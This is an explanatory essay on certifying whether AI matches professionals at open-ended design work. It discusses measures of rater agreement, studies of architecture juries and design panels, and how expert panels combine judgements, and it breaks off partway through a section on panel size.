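# Who can certify that an AI matches experts at open-ended design work

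## What it means to certify that an AI matches design experts

Open-ended design is work to a brief that has many good answers. Architecture, product design, graphic design and software interface design consist largely of such work, and AI models now produce a good deal of it, including posters, web pages, concept sketches and floor plans. Expert parity is the claim that an AI's work is, by a stated test, as good as that of qualified professionals. Certifying parity means declaring it to people who will rely on the claim, such as a town choosing who will design its new library, and taking responsibility for that declaration. This is easiest where there is ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on the judges and that anyone can use to check a verdict. Design has ground truth for only part of what matters, so for the rest a certifier depends on experts, who often disagree.

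### One brief, many good answers

A town's brief for a small library might specify 600 square metres, a budget of €3.6 million, and a site that falls four metres from the street to a stream. The building must have a reading room, a children's area, a meeting room that residents can use after closing time, and step-free access throughout. One architect might build down the slope in terraces joined by a ramp. Another might put the entrance on a bridge at street level, with the children's area below it opening onto the bank. A third might bury half the library in the hillside and make its roof a public square. All of these could be good libraries, and the brief gives no basis for ranking them.

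Some questions about the schemes have the same answer whoever checks. Anyone with the drawings can add up the floor area, measure the gradient of the ramp and compare the escape routes with the building code. A quantity surveyor can estimate the cost, though less precisely. Other questions call for judgement, such as whether the building fits its street, whether the town will want to live with its character, and whether parents and librarians will find the children's area useful. The town can partly check usefulness by counting visitors a few years later, but a jury has to choose before then.

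The difference between checking and judging has legal force in California, because a city's power to refuse housing on design grounds depends on whether the project breaks an "objective" standard. In *California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund v. City of San Mateo* (2021), the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether a design guideline was objective. The proposed apartment building was 38 feet tall, clearly within the 45-foot limit, but San Mateo also asked for "a transition or step in height" wherever neighbouring buildings differ by more than one storey. The city's planning staff and design consultant first thought the scheme acceptable, partly because a row of large trees would soften the difference. The planning commission and city council later decided that the upper floors did not step back enough. The court found both views reasonable and concluded that the guideline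 was therefore not objective. Under the definition that California's legislature has since adopted, an objective standard must be "uniformly verifiable by reference to an external and uniform benchmark".

A city can make a judged quality checkable by picking a number. San Mateo did this along one of its avenues by requiring any part of a building above 30 feet to step back at least 8 feet. Two inspectors can measure the 8 feet and agree, but whether that is enough to make the building suit its surroundings is still a matter of judgment. Many of the things a client wants from a library are hard to reduce to a number even in this way. The City of Carlsbad's *Citywide objective design standards* gives, as an example of a subjective guideline, the advice that doors and porches should face the street "to promote social interaction". An inspector can tell from the drawings which way a door faces,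 but not whether anyone will stop and talk.

Only some parts of a design brief have a ground truth, and a certifier needs to say which. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, held that social problems have no solutions "in the sense of definitive and objective answers". Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, say much the same of creative work, where in their view "there is no ground truth to approximate". Taken literally, that is too strong, because the professionals they recruited agreed more about whether an image or a web page followed its prompt than about whether it looked good.

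### Measuring, inferring and certifying

Certifying that an AI matches design experts depends on two separate steps that come first, measuring quality and inferring parity. Measuring quality means collecting scores or comparisons of particular works under stated conditions. Inferring parity means concluding from those results that the AI is as good as professionals over a wider range of work. Certifying means issuing that conclusion to people who will act on it.

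Product regulators already separate these acts. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a "determination" (testing, inspection or audit), then a decision on whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements, and then an "attestation", a statement issued on the basis of that decision. A test report alone is therefore not an attestation. The primer also describes surveillance, the repeated checking that keeps an attestation valid. Surveillance is important for AI because a developer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

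OpenAI's benchmark study *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes a measurement and an inference but no certification. Professionals in 44 occupations compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by people in the same occupation, and weighed style and aesthetics as well as correctness. On 220 tasks, they judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, better than or equal to the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. From this measurement, *GDPval* inferred that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". It did not assure any client that a model could replace a professional, and it gave a good reason for caution: every task was fully specified and allowed no back-and-forth, which is what most library commissions consist of.

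Inference can turn on a choice that no measurement settles. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DesignTaste*, derived 403 open briefs from prize-winning posters, packaging, books and other works. They had six image models answer each brief, and had a single AI judge score every answer, along with the prize-winning original, on five qualities. One model, ArtArk, came out above the prize-winners overall, by 79.6 points to 78.3 on posters and by 80.7 to 80.3 on the other works. On originality it came out below them, by 5.8 and 4.4 points. Originality carried 30% of the total. Had the researchers given it more than about 43% for posters, or 36% for the rest, the prize-winners would have led, with every image and every score unchanged. How much originality is worth depends on the client. (The benchmark's public code also sits under an account named ArtArk-AI, and anyone thinking of relying on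 the result would want to know what connects the testers with the model.)

A certifier also has to specify which professionals the AI matches. An AI could match the typical qualified architect, for example, but still do worse than architects who win competitions.

The standard definitions of certification do not limit it to checkable qualities. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, a "specified requirement" can be general or detailed, and an inspector can use professional judgement to decide on a general one. However, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the standard's wording, warns that the assurance certification gives "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

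Several parties could declare that an AI matches design experts. Its developer could do so, in what Carnahan and Phelps call a supplier's declaration of conformity. Experts hired by the developer could sign instead, though ISO/IEC classes an outside body's work as the provider's own if the provider controls that body. Clients could certify the AI themselves or through a purchasing agency. An independent evaluator with no stake in selling or using the model could also certify it, as could a professional body such as an institute of architects. Another AI model could supply the verdict. Standards bodies reserve "certification" for attestation by an independent party, but this section uses the term more loosely. Here, a certifier is whoever declares that the AI matches experts and takes responsibility for that claim.

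### Agreement and correctness

Any certifier who relies on judges needs to know their inter-rater reliability, which is how much different judges agree about the same work, and the validity of their ratings, which is whether the ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. Reliability is much easier to quantify than validity.

The simplest number is percentage agreement, the share of works on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that judges agree some of the time by luck. Suppose two jurors sort 100 library schemes into pass and fail, each passes half of them, and they agree on 70. Two jurors tossing coins would also pass about half each. Both would pass a given scheme with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both would fail it with probability 0.25, so they would agree on about 50 schemes without looking at one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the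 observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40.$$

The jurors' agreement is 40% of the way from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1). A negative value would mean that they agree less often than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance can lower the measure of agreement even when raw agreement rises. If the jurors are lenient, each passing 90 schemes in 100, and they agree on 85, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Raw agreement is 15 points higher than in the previous example, but kappa is less than half as large. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. That would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 if they had chosen between two equally common verdicts, but ties change the calculation.

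For scores on a scale, researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the works and not from the judges or noise. In symbols,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{works}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{works}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. If the schemes differ in quality with a variance of 2, while differences in the jurors' severity and plain inconsistency add 1 each, the ICC is 2/4 = 0.50. That figure describes one juror's score. Averaging four jurors divides the unwanted variance by four, and the ICC of the average is 2/2.5 = 0.80. A reader therefore has to ask which of the two a study reports. Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, in *AI Judges in Design*, a study of AI models that rate design sketches, use the definition for the average, and note that researchers usually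 accept 0.7 or more. In the example the panel clears that bar and none of its members does.

The ICC also depends on how much the works differ in quality. If the same four jurors judge a shortlist of strong schemes whose variance in quality is 0.5 instead of 2, the ICC of their average drops from 0.80 to 0.50, even though they judge as carefully as before. This is a problem for testing parity, because a parity test becomes interesting just when the AI's work and the professionals' work have become close in quality.

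Kappa and the ICC measure agreement among raters, not validity. Jurors who see each library only as a rendering at dusk may agree almost perfectly on the one with glowing windows, but their agreement is very little evidence that anyone can read there. Chen and colleagues gave their AI judge one image per work, even when the work was a book, so its scores cannot reflect what the book is like to use. Carnahan and Phelps similarly argue that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord, and not its heating element, cannot show that the pot is safe.

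Judges can also agree because they copy one another. *UI-Bench* (2025), a comparison of AI tools that build apps from text, cites a finding by Muchnik and colleagues that a single early up-vote can raise a post's final score by about 25%. Judges who work blind and separately can't copy one another, but they may still agree because they picked up the same taste at the same schools.

Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Hopkins and colleagues argue that when professionals differ over aesthetic direction, they are reporting real differences of taste, which averaging discards. If one juror prefers the buried library and another the bridge, the average describes neither juror's preference. Averaging does help when two jurors disagree because one of them missed a staircase in the plan. Kappa and the ICC don't distinguish these two kinds of disagreement, so a certifier has to read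 the jurors' reasons to tell them apart.

The validity of scores also depends on how they are used. Ratings of concept sketches may be a sound basis for choosing finalists but weak evidence that an AI can complete a library project from first design to opening.

### The experts as standard and as instrument

A pressure gauge can test a water pipe independently of the people who make pipes, but design has no such instrument. Professionals produce the designs that the AI must match, and professionals also judge whether it has matched them. Edwards and colleagues describe the Consensual Assessment Technique, a widely used method for rating creativity, as averaging experts' scores "to arrive at a reliable ground truth for creativity". Such an average can be very reliable, but because it consists of the judges' opinions, it cannot reveal a mistake they share.

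Mistakes that experts share therefore become part of the standard. If architects as a group overrate dramatic staircases, an AI that draws them will do better than an AI whose plainer libraries would serve readers better.

Poor judging makes it easier for an AI to appear to match experts. Suppose jurors compare 100 pairs of library designs, each with one by a professional and one by an AI, and the professional's design is better in 80 of them, as years of use would eventually show. Jurors who pick the better design 90% of the time will give the AI about 26 wins. Those who pick it 60% of the time will give it about 44, and those who guess at random will give it about 50. A result near 50% is therefore weak evidence of parity until the certifier has shown that the same jurors can tell good work from bad.

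The threshold for who counts as an expert determines who judges the AI's work, and it can affect the quality of the work the AI is judged against. Edwards and colleagues cite the view that expert judges need "at least some formal training and experience in the target domain". For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, and its experts averaged fourteen.

The California court could avoid the problem because the law required it to set aside any standard that needed judgement. A certifier of design parity has to judge fit, character and usefulness, because a certificate that left them out would show only that the AI can count square metres and read a building code. The certifier can still publish the criteria before seeing any drawings. The court faulted San Mateo for asking it to accept a standard made objective only by "an after-the-fact interpretive gloss", and a jury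 would be open to the same criticism if it decided what "character" meant after seeing which library the AI had drawn. The certifier can also look for evidence from outside the panel, such as how people use the finished building, although that evidence comes late and reflects much besides the design.

Edwards and colleagues ask whether an AI judge differs from an expert by more than one expert differs from another. The same comparison can work for an AI that makes designs, but any claim of parity then depends on the quality of the panel, because the more the experts disagree, the larger the gap between the AI's work and a professional's that could go unnoticed.

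## How far design experts agree with one another

Design experts agree more often than chance would produce, but less often than a client might expect. When two professional designers pick the better of two screen designs, they choose the same one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this disagreement does not matter to a certifier. A juror who marks everything low does not distort a comparison between an AI and a professional if the same juror marks both, but a juror who rewards a different quality from everyone else can reverse the result.

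### Juries in architecture schools

Architecture students usually present their drawings and models to a jury of teachers and practitioners, who question them and give marks. Schools keep the marks, so researchers can analyse them.

One of the larger samples comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In *Exploring The Reliability, Time Efficiency, And Fairness Of Comparative Judgement*, Van den Heuvel and Bohm (2023) analysed the marks of 820 applicants to its architecture degree, each of whom had submitted two drawings and a short text. Two teachers, one from architecture and one from urbanism, marked each submission with a rubric, a written list of criteria that carry set marks. The intraclass correlation was 0.46, but they don't specify whether that describes one teacher's mark or the average of two. If it describes one teacher's mark, the figure for the average would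 be about 0.63. If it describes the average, the figure for one teacher's mark would be about 0.30. Either way, reliability is below the 0.7 that researchers usually want.

When two teachers' scores differed by 9 points or more out of 30, a third teacher reviewed the submission. This happened for 69 submissions, and the correlation between the first two teachers' scores on them was −0.07. That correlation means little, because these submissions were selected for disagreement.

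Thirteen of the same teachers then judged a random 40 of the submissions again, this time by pairwise comparison. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.60, but the correlation was only 0.22 among the 21 applicants the school had admitted and 0.37 among the 19 it had rejected. Neither of these two figures is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Under the new ranking, four of the admitted applicants would have lost their places to four of the rejected ones. The teachers could apparently tell strong work from weak, but had trouble ordering works of similar quality, which judges must do in a test of parity.

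Agreement can also grow as jurors work together. Pavlovic (2021), in *An Analysis of Grading Discrepancy in Architectural Juries*, followed 29 students through a summer course at a Turkish university in 2018 and compared each juror's own mark with the grade the jury then agreed on. Each of the two interim juries had two jurors, and the final one had two or four. The average gap fell from 25.3% of the jury's grade at the first jury to 16.2% at the second and 12.9% at the last, or from about 18 marks to about 9 on a grade of 70. The share of marks within 10% of the jury's grade rose only from 26% to 28%, so the average gap seems to have shrunk mainly because very large disagreements became rarer.

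Pavlovic suggests that the designs had become complete enough to judge more objectively, and that the jurors had learned to cooperate. The first explanation would reassure a certifier more than the second. The jury's grade is also a poor standard for assessing individual jurors, because they set it themselves. At one final jury, one lecturer's marks differed from the jury's by 5.5% on average and another's by 20%. The first lecturer may have judged better or may only have been better at persuading the other jurors.

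Santos (2020), in *Examining the Value of Jury Critique for Architectural Design Studio Courses*, compared the marks that outside jurors and the staff who had taught the course gave to 109 second-year students at the University of the Philippines. The seven jurors were all architects who also teach. The jury's average mark did not differ significantly from the staff's on three of six projects, and the jurors' averages did not differ significantly from one another on three of the five projects with usable data. Santos describes the first result as validity and the second as reliability. However, both tests compare only average marks, so they can detect that one juror marks more harshly than another but would miss two jurors who ranked the class in opposite orders with similar averages.

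The jurors were not much troubled by disagreement. Only two of the six who answered a survey thought jurors' total scores should ideally be close to one another. One wrote that a jury is sometimes there "to look at a project in a different light".

In Nigeria, the published marks make it possible to separate severity from ranking. Two sets of assessors mark master's theses in architecture there: professors from other universities, and representatives of the professional bodies that register architects. Alagbe, Oluwatayo and colleagues (2015), in *Difference in grading parameters in architectural schools*, compared their marks for 23 theses at Covenant University. The professors gave 61.2 on average and the professionals 53.4, so the professionals were harsher by nearly 8 marks. The standard deviations were 5.94 for the professors' marks, 4.68 for the professionals' and 6.33 for the difference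 between the two. Together these imply the correlation between the two sets of marks:

$$r = \frac{5.94^2 + 4.68^2 - 6.33^2}{2 \times 5.94 \times 4.68} \approx 0.31.$$

The professionals were stricter than the professors and also ranked the students in a rather different order. One likely reason is that the two groups used different marking sheets. On the professors' sheet, creativity and functionality were each worth 15 marks out of 100. On the professionals' sheet, functionality was worth 35, working drawings 25 and creativity nothing. This was a single year group at one school, but the problem is general. An AI that designs inventive buildings but produces thin technical drawings could match experts on the professors' sheet and fail on the professionals' sheet.

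### Choosing between two designs

In pairwise comparison, jurors only pick a winner, so they cannot be harsh or lenient, but their agreement is still low. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers, each with at least a year's professional experience, to compare the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of the pairs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. They agreed most about forms (72%) and least about terms pages, cameras, media players and login screens (54% to 57%). The designers could also say that the winner was "much better", which one did in fewer than 1% of comparisons and another in about 94%.

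Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to group the explanations. Some designers wanted calm screens with few options, and others wanted more information in one view. Some found light themes trustworthy, while others thought dark ones more premium. Some thought photographs added warmth, and others thought they got in the way. Few of these disagreements seem to come from one designer noticing a flaw that another had missed.

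Graphic designers show a similar pattern. For *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues had two groups of five professionals rank the work of four image models on briefs such as posters, logos and invitations. Over all nine criteria, the five designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs and split three to two on 47%. If they had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on about 6% and split three to two on about 63%. Their agreement was therefore better than chance, but not strong. By the paper's measure, the designers agreed about as much as ordinary people do about films.

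Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the designers fell into rival camps of taste. They counted cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Random rankings of four works by five people would produce a cycle on 21% of briefs. The designers produced one on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that there were no camps, just one weak common order with individual noise. But a low rate of cycles doesn't rule out two camps. If five designers split three against two, the larger camp would win every vote and there would be no cycles. A high rate of cycles requires at least three conflicting orders.

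With agreement this low, the number of judges matters a great deal, and some benchmarks use very few. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), which compares AI design systems, used twelve designers as judges for 185 tasks. Only two of them covered architecture, interiors, exhibitions and landscape, and a different pair might well have preferred another system.

### Design review in planning

Real building projects also go before panels of experts. In England, design review panels advise planning authorities on proposed schemes. In many American cities, a project needs a review board's approval before it can be built. The Design Council's *Design Review Principles and Practice* (2019) describes the reviewers as practitioners with "the skills to appraise schemes objectively". If so, two panels that saw the same drawings should reach much the same view, but researchers have seldom checked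 whether they do.

Carmona (2018), in *Reviewing design review (in London)*, summarises a study of 12 projects and eight London panels that included interviews with applicants, designers, panellists and panel managers. Interviewees were overwhelmingly positive, and many thought that review had improved designs fundamentally. Carmona warns that panels lose credibility when their membership changes between reviews of the same scheme, and advises against appointing people with very fixed views on style. Both points imply that the verdict depends on who sits on the panel, but the study does not measure how much. Carmona also notes that most panels fail to collect feedback on their own work.

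Applicants in Santa Barbara, California, have been less enthusiastic. In the city's *SFDB Survey Report* (2023), about 40% of respondents agreed that the design board had made their project better, and 60% disagreed. Applicants have a stake in the matter, as do panel managers in London, and neither group's satisfaction shows whether a second board would have asked for the same changes.

Nasar and Grannis (1999), in *Design Review Reviewed*, compared discretionary review with fixed rules about appearance and found that the rules may make new buildings compatible with their surroundings more efficiently. This finding doesn't show whether reviewers agree, but it suggests a way to avoid depending on their agreement. According to *Zoning Practice* (2026), a publication of the American Planning Association, a growing number of American local authorities have replaced design guidelines that can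 be "vague, contradictory, and legally perilous" with objective standards, much as California has for housing.

London Forum's *design review panels* (2025) reports that in Britain, the organisation Urban Design Learning has published a code of conduct for panels, based on 110 responses to its survey of local authorities, that aims to make their advice trusted and consistent. Sending the same drawings to two panels, without telling either about the other, would test consistency more directly. Until someone does this regularly, a professional body that offers its panels as certifiers of AI can cite their experience but cannot show that they are reliable.

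### Architects and the public

Even perfect agreement among architects would not show that anyone else shares their view. In Brown and Gifford (2001), *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, eight architects and 27 laypeople viewed slides of 42 large buildings from the 1980s and 1990s and rated each building from 1 ("terrible architecture") to 10 ("excellent architecture"). The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.14.

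Noise does not explain the low correlation between the architects and the laypeople. The intraclass correlation was 0.83 for the average of the eight architects and 0.85 for the average of the 27 laypeople, so each average was stable. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation between the groups only to about 0.17. Each group had a standard, but the two standards were almost unrelated. A single judge's ratings were much less stable, since the same figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.38 for one architect and 0.17 for one layperson.

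Another 25 architects tried to predict how laypeople would rate the buildings. They correctly expected the public to be more generous overall, but their predictions for particular buildings correlated at just 0.16 with the public's ratings, compared with 0.74 with the first group of architects' own ratings. For example, the first group gave the Disney headquarters in Burbank 2.4 and the public gave it 7.3, but the second group predicted that the public would give it 2.4. Architects with more years of practice did not predict better. In a related study, *Why architects and laypersons judge buildings differently*, Gifford, Hine and colleagues (2002) traced the gap between architects' and laypeople's judgments to how each group interprets a building's physical features.

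The gap does not always appear. *Differences between young architects' and non-architects' aesthetic evaluation of buildings* (Šafárová, Pírko and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with 40 family houses and 109 Czechs in their twenties, about half of them architecture students or recent graduates. The two groups gave almost identical average ratings (5.08 and 5.09), and each predicted the other's ratings well. The participants were younger and the buildings more familiar than in the earlier study, so this result does not refute it. Architects may acquire their distinctive taste in practice rather than at school, or people may disagree less about houses than about office towers.

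The choice of buildings affected agreement among the architects too. For the young Czech architects, the intraclass correlation for a single judge is about 0.75, twice the Canadian figure. The houses came from four sharply different styles, including the "McMansion", an oversized mixture of styles that Czech architects often criticise. Judges who share a dislike of one category will agree a great deal even if they cannot rank the works within it.

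The Canadian result means that a certifier who chooses a jury also chooses a standard. Architects could judge an AI to be their equal while the people who use its buildings are disappointed, or the reverse. Developers can also aim at either standard. In *LLMs Judging Architecture* (2025), a language model told to apply particular emotional and geometrical criteria compared three pairs of proposed structures, and its choices closely matched public opinion polls. A town that wants its library to please residents might reasonably prefer the public's standard, but then the certificate should not claim that experts judge the AI to be their equal.

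### Five sources of disagreement

Jurors' marks can differ for at least five reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The marks below are invented and cover four schemes for the town library. Juror A's first set is the baseline, but it is not necessarily correct.

| Juror | Terraces | Bridge | Buried | Courtyard | Why the marks differ from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | (baseline) |
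| B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | Severity: B takes ten marks off everything |
| C | 55 | 45 | 65 | 55 | Criteria: C cares more about use than appearance |
| D | 70 | 60 | 65 | 40 | Taste: D happens to love the buried scheme |
| A, a month later | 65 | 67 | 48 | 42 | Occasion: A's own judgement has shifted |
| E | 70 | 60 | 65 | 40 | Knowledge: E once taught the buried scheme's architect |

B gives every scheme a different mark from A but picks the same one as best. C's marks have the same average as A's, but C picks a different winner. That is roughly what happens when two juries use different marking sheets, as in Nigeria, or when one designer values calm screens and another values dense ones.

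A judge's marks for the same work can change over a month, but most juries see each work only once, so the change is easy to miss. A certifier can measure it by having the judge mark some works again without being told which ones are repeats. If a judge can't reproduce their own ranking, we shouldn't expect another judge to reproduce it.

D and E gave identical marks for different reasons, and nobody could tell them apart by analysing the marks. Hiding the architects' names would bring E's 65 back to 50 and leave D's unchanged. In the Philippine study, Santos suspected that the teaching staff had a problem like E's, since they had watched the students work for months and may have found it hard to mark only the final result. Knowing that an AI made a design could sway a juror in the same way, which is one reason to run trials blind.

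### What a Rasch model can remove

Severity is the easiest of the five to correct. The many-facet Rasch model does so by treating each mark as the joint result of several influences, or facets, usually the quality of the work, the severity of the juror and the difficulty of the criterion. In the simplest case, a juror decides only whether a work passes or fails on a criterion. If $\theta_n$ is the quality of work $n$, $\alpha_j$ the severity of juror $j$ and $\delta_i$ the difficulty of criterion $i$, the model is

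$$\ln\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_i.$$

If a work has quality 1 and a criterion has difficulty 0, a juror of severity 0 passes the work with probability 0.73, a juror of severity 1 with probability 0.50, and a juror of severity 2 with probability 0.27. For a scale with more than two scores, the model gives the log-odds of one score against the score just below it, and subtracts a further term for the difficulty of that step.

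A computer then finds the values that best account for all the marks at once. In the table, B gives lower marks than A to the same four schemes, so the model attributes the difference to B and adjusts for it. A scheme's adjusted score estimates what it would get from a juror of average severity. This works only if schemes are assigned so that the jurors are linked by schemes they have in common. If A had marked only the terraces and the bridge, and B only the other two schemes, nobody could tell from the marks whether B was harsh or B's two schemes were poor.

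The correction matters most when different jurors mark the AI's work and the professionals' work, because a harsh juror could then lower only one side's marks. It doesn't address the other four sources of disagreement. The model assumes that jurors would rank works alike apart from random noise, and C, D and E don't fit that assumption. Their marks show misfit, meaning they lie further from the model's predictions than noise would explain. An analyst can add a term for each combination of juror and criterion, and may then find that C is harsh about appearance and generous about use. This shows that C is unusual, but not whether C or A has the better idea of a library. If every juror overrates works with glowing windows, the marks show no misfit, and the model overestimates the quality of those works.

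Experts can still disagree substantially after differences in severity are removed. Adding 7.8 to every mark the professionals gave in the Nigerian study would make the two averages equal, but the correlation would stay at 0.31, because adding a constant does not change anyone's ranking. The designers in *DesignPref* chose between two designs at a time, so severity could not affect their answers, yet they disagreed on more than a third of the pairs.

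### Whether rubrics improve judgement or narrow it

Schools more often try to deal with differing criteria by writing them down. In *Transparent Assessment Model in Architecture Design Studio*, Hassanpour and Ani (2015) used questionnaires and Rasch measurement to test a criteria-based grading system at Eastern Mediterranean University. They argue that the system makes grading more explicit and less complex. A rubric plausibly improves judgement too. Jurors who have to give a mark for circulation will look at the stairs, and a juror who would otherwise have been swayed by the rendering may notice that the children's area has no toilet.

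Plowright and Cole (2012) give the best support for this view in *Bringing Structure to Judging Success in Architectural Design*. They defined five qualities (thoroughness, informativeness, organisation, synthesis and evocativeness) and had six critics rate the projects of 12 student teams in three rounds. The critics agreed closely with one another, and each critic's ratings were highly consistent across rounds. Evocativeness cannot be measured objectively, so the critics were not agreeing only on measurable qualities. However, twelve projects is a small sample, and critics can learn to apply even a poor definition consistently.

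On the opposing view, rubrics raise agreement by leaving out whatever people disagree about. The Nigerian professionals' marking sheet includes no marks for creativity, which Alagbe and colleagues link to the lack of consensus on what creativity is. In the graphic designers' rankings, two designers agreed on about 61% of pairs when they judged whether the text requested in the brief had appeared correctly, but on only 55% when they judged colour harmony. A rubric that put more weight on correct text and less on colour would therefore look more reliable, even if the designers were no better at judging designs.

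Designers did not agree more often when they judged a named criterion. In the group that judged aesthetics, two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs when they gave an overall preference, and on 55% to 57% when they judged mood, visual hierarchy, typography or colour harmony. The differences are small and the designers saw different briefs for each criterion, so this is only weak evidence that dividing a judgement into named parts does not by itself improve agreement.

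Using a rubric, the teachers at Delft reached an intraclass correlation of only 0.46. When some of them compared submissions in pairs without the rubric, the resulting ranking had a reliability of 0.61. Van den Heuvel and Bohm think this favours comparison, but note that the two measures differ. The difference matters because each place in the ranking was based on 14 to 16 comparisons, while each rubric mark came from only one or two teachers. Most of the teachers still trusted the rubric more, because it turned their judgement into numbers instead of relying on an overall feeling, though others said the rubric left too much room for interpretation. When comparing, the teachers spent an average of about a minute on each pair, and many looked at the drawings but skipped the text.

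Both views can be true of the same rubric, and for some qualities a certifier could test which matters more. Two groups of jurors would mark a set of completed libraries from the original drawings, one group with the rubric and one without. The certifier would then compare both sets of marks with an outcome that neither group controls, such as how easily visitors find their way around. If the rubric raised agreement and also made the marks better predictors of use, it improved judgement, but if it only raised agreement, the jurors had merely converged. A quality such as character has no outside measure, so the certifier can only publish the rubric and let clients see what it omits. The Nigerian professionals' sheet, for example, omits originality, so an AI could earn full marks and a certificate of parity without any juror considering it.

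## How panels combine expert judgements of design

One expert's opinion is a weak basis for certifying a design, so a certifier will usually ask several experts and combine their opinions. The jurors can mark the works separately and average their marks, compare works two at a time and use a statistical model to rank them, or confer until they agree. Each method reduces the effect of one juror's oversight or unusual taste, but none corrects a mistake that the whole panel makes, and each can make a divided panel look more united than it is.

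### The Consensual Assessment Technique

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique (CAT) in 1982 as a way to measure creativity without first defining it. She counted a work as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) describes the procedure. A researcher collects works that people made for the same or similar tasks and recruits judges who know the field. Each judge rates the works alone, without training, discussion or a definition of creativity. Each sees them in a different random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same works. Judges compare the works with one another, not with the best work in the field. When the task is new, they also rate technical execution and aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings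 merely reflect those qualities. If the ratings are reliable enough, usually 0.7 or more, each work's score is its average rating.

Most researchers calculate a panel's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of the panel's average rating rather than of a single judge's ratings. Alpha is unaffected by how severe each judge is, so two judges count as perfectly consistent even if one always marks two points lower than the other.

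With a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variance in the average marks is noise. If the averages have a standard deviation of one point on a six-point scale, each has a standard error of √0.3, or about 0.55 points, so two works must differ by about 1.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Researchers can tolerate this much error when they compare large groups of works, because the errors average out, but it is too much for a town choosing between two library designs.

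The rule about who may judge is harder to apply when testing whether an AI matches experts than in ordinary research. Amabile asked that judges know the field at least as well as the people who made the works. Some later researchers want judges who are clearly more expert than the makers. Professionals who rate students' work satisfy both rules, but when the makers are professionals, the stricter rule would exclude most of their colleagues.

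*A CAT with caveats* (Jeffries, 2015) tested the technique on graphic design. Two pilot studies produced alphas of 0.56 and 0.69. In the main study, 16 professional designers with 7 to 35 years' experience rated 60 student pieces. Half the pieces turned a word into a picture of its meaning, and half set two images side by side. For each task, eight designers followed standard instructions, with alphas of 0.73 and 0.75. The other eight, who were told to ignore technical execution, reached 0.82 and 0.80.

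Jeffries concludes that the extra instruction helps, although the gain is small. The rise in reliability since the pilots may owe more to the choice of works. For the main study, Jeffries used the students' grades to pick five pieces at each of six quality levels, and a wide spread of quality raises reliability. The pilot that reached 0.69 used pieces from accomplished designers' own websites, which Jeffries suspects were too alike in quality. A test of whether an AI matches experts is closer to that pilot than to the main study.

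Two panels can also rank the same works differently even when both pass the threshold. The average marks from Jeffries's two groups correlated at 0.62 on the paired images. The groups had different instructions, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because they were judging different things. A certifier who published only the alphas would have hidden this disagreement.

Panels rate works relative to one another, so a high score means only that a work stands out in its set. Some designers in Jeffries's study found it hard to label a piece "most creative" when it was weak by the standards of their profession. A certifier therefore has to include professional work in the same set as the AI's and choose it carefully, since an AI can match poor examples with equally poor work.

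### How many judges a panel needs

Amabile gave no fixed number of judges and advised using as many as it took to reach acceptable agreement. Others have offered five to ten, or the view of Silvia and colleagues, whom Cseh and Jeffries quote, that "one is clearly not enough; 20 seems like overkill". The Spearman-Brown formula gives a better answer. Let $r$ be the reliability of one judge's marks. Averaging $k$ judges divides the unwanted share of the variance, $1 - r$, by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

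$$R = \frac{r}{r + (1 - r)/k} = \frac{k r}{1 + (k - 1) r}.$$

In a study by Edwards and colleagues, two experts' ratings of the creativity of product sketches had an intraclass correlation of 0.24. If that is one judge's reliability, a panel of two has a reliability of (2 × 0.24) / (1 + 0.24), or 0.39. It would take eight judges to pass 0.7 and thirteen to pass 0.8. If one judge's reliability were 0.43, it would take four judges to pass 0.7.

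| One judge's reliability | Where the figure comes from | Judges for 0.7 | Judges for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | College students rating poems | 21 | 36 |
| 0.24 | Design experts rating the creativity of sketches | 8 | 13 |
| 0.33 | Poets rating poems | 5 | 9 |
| 0.38 | Canadian architects rating large buildings | 4 | 7 |
| 0.43 | Invented, for comparison | 4 | 6 |

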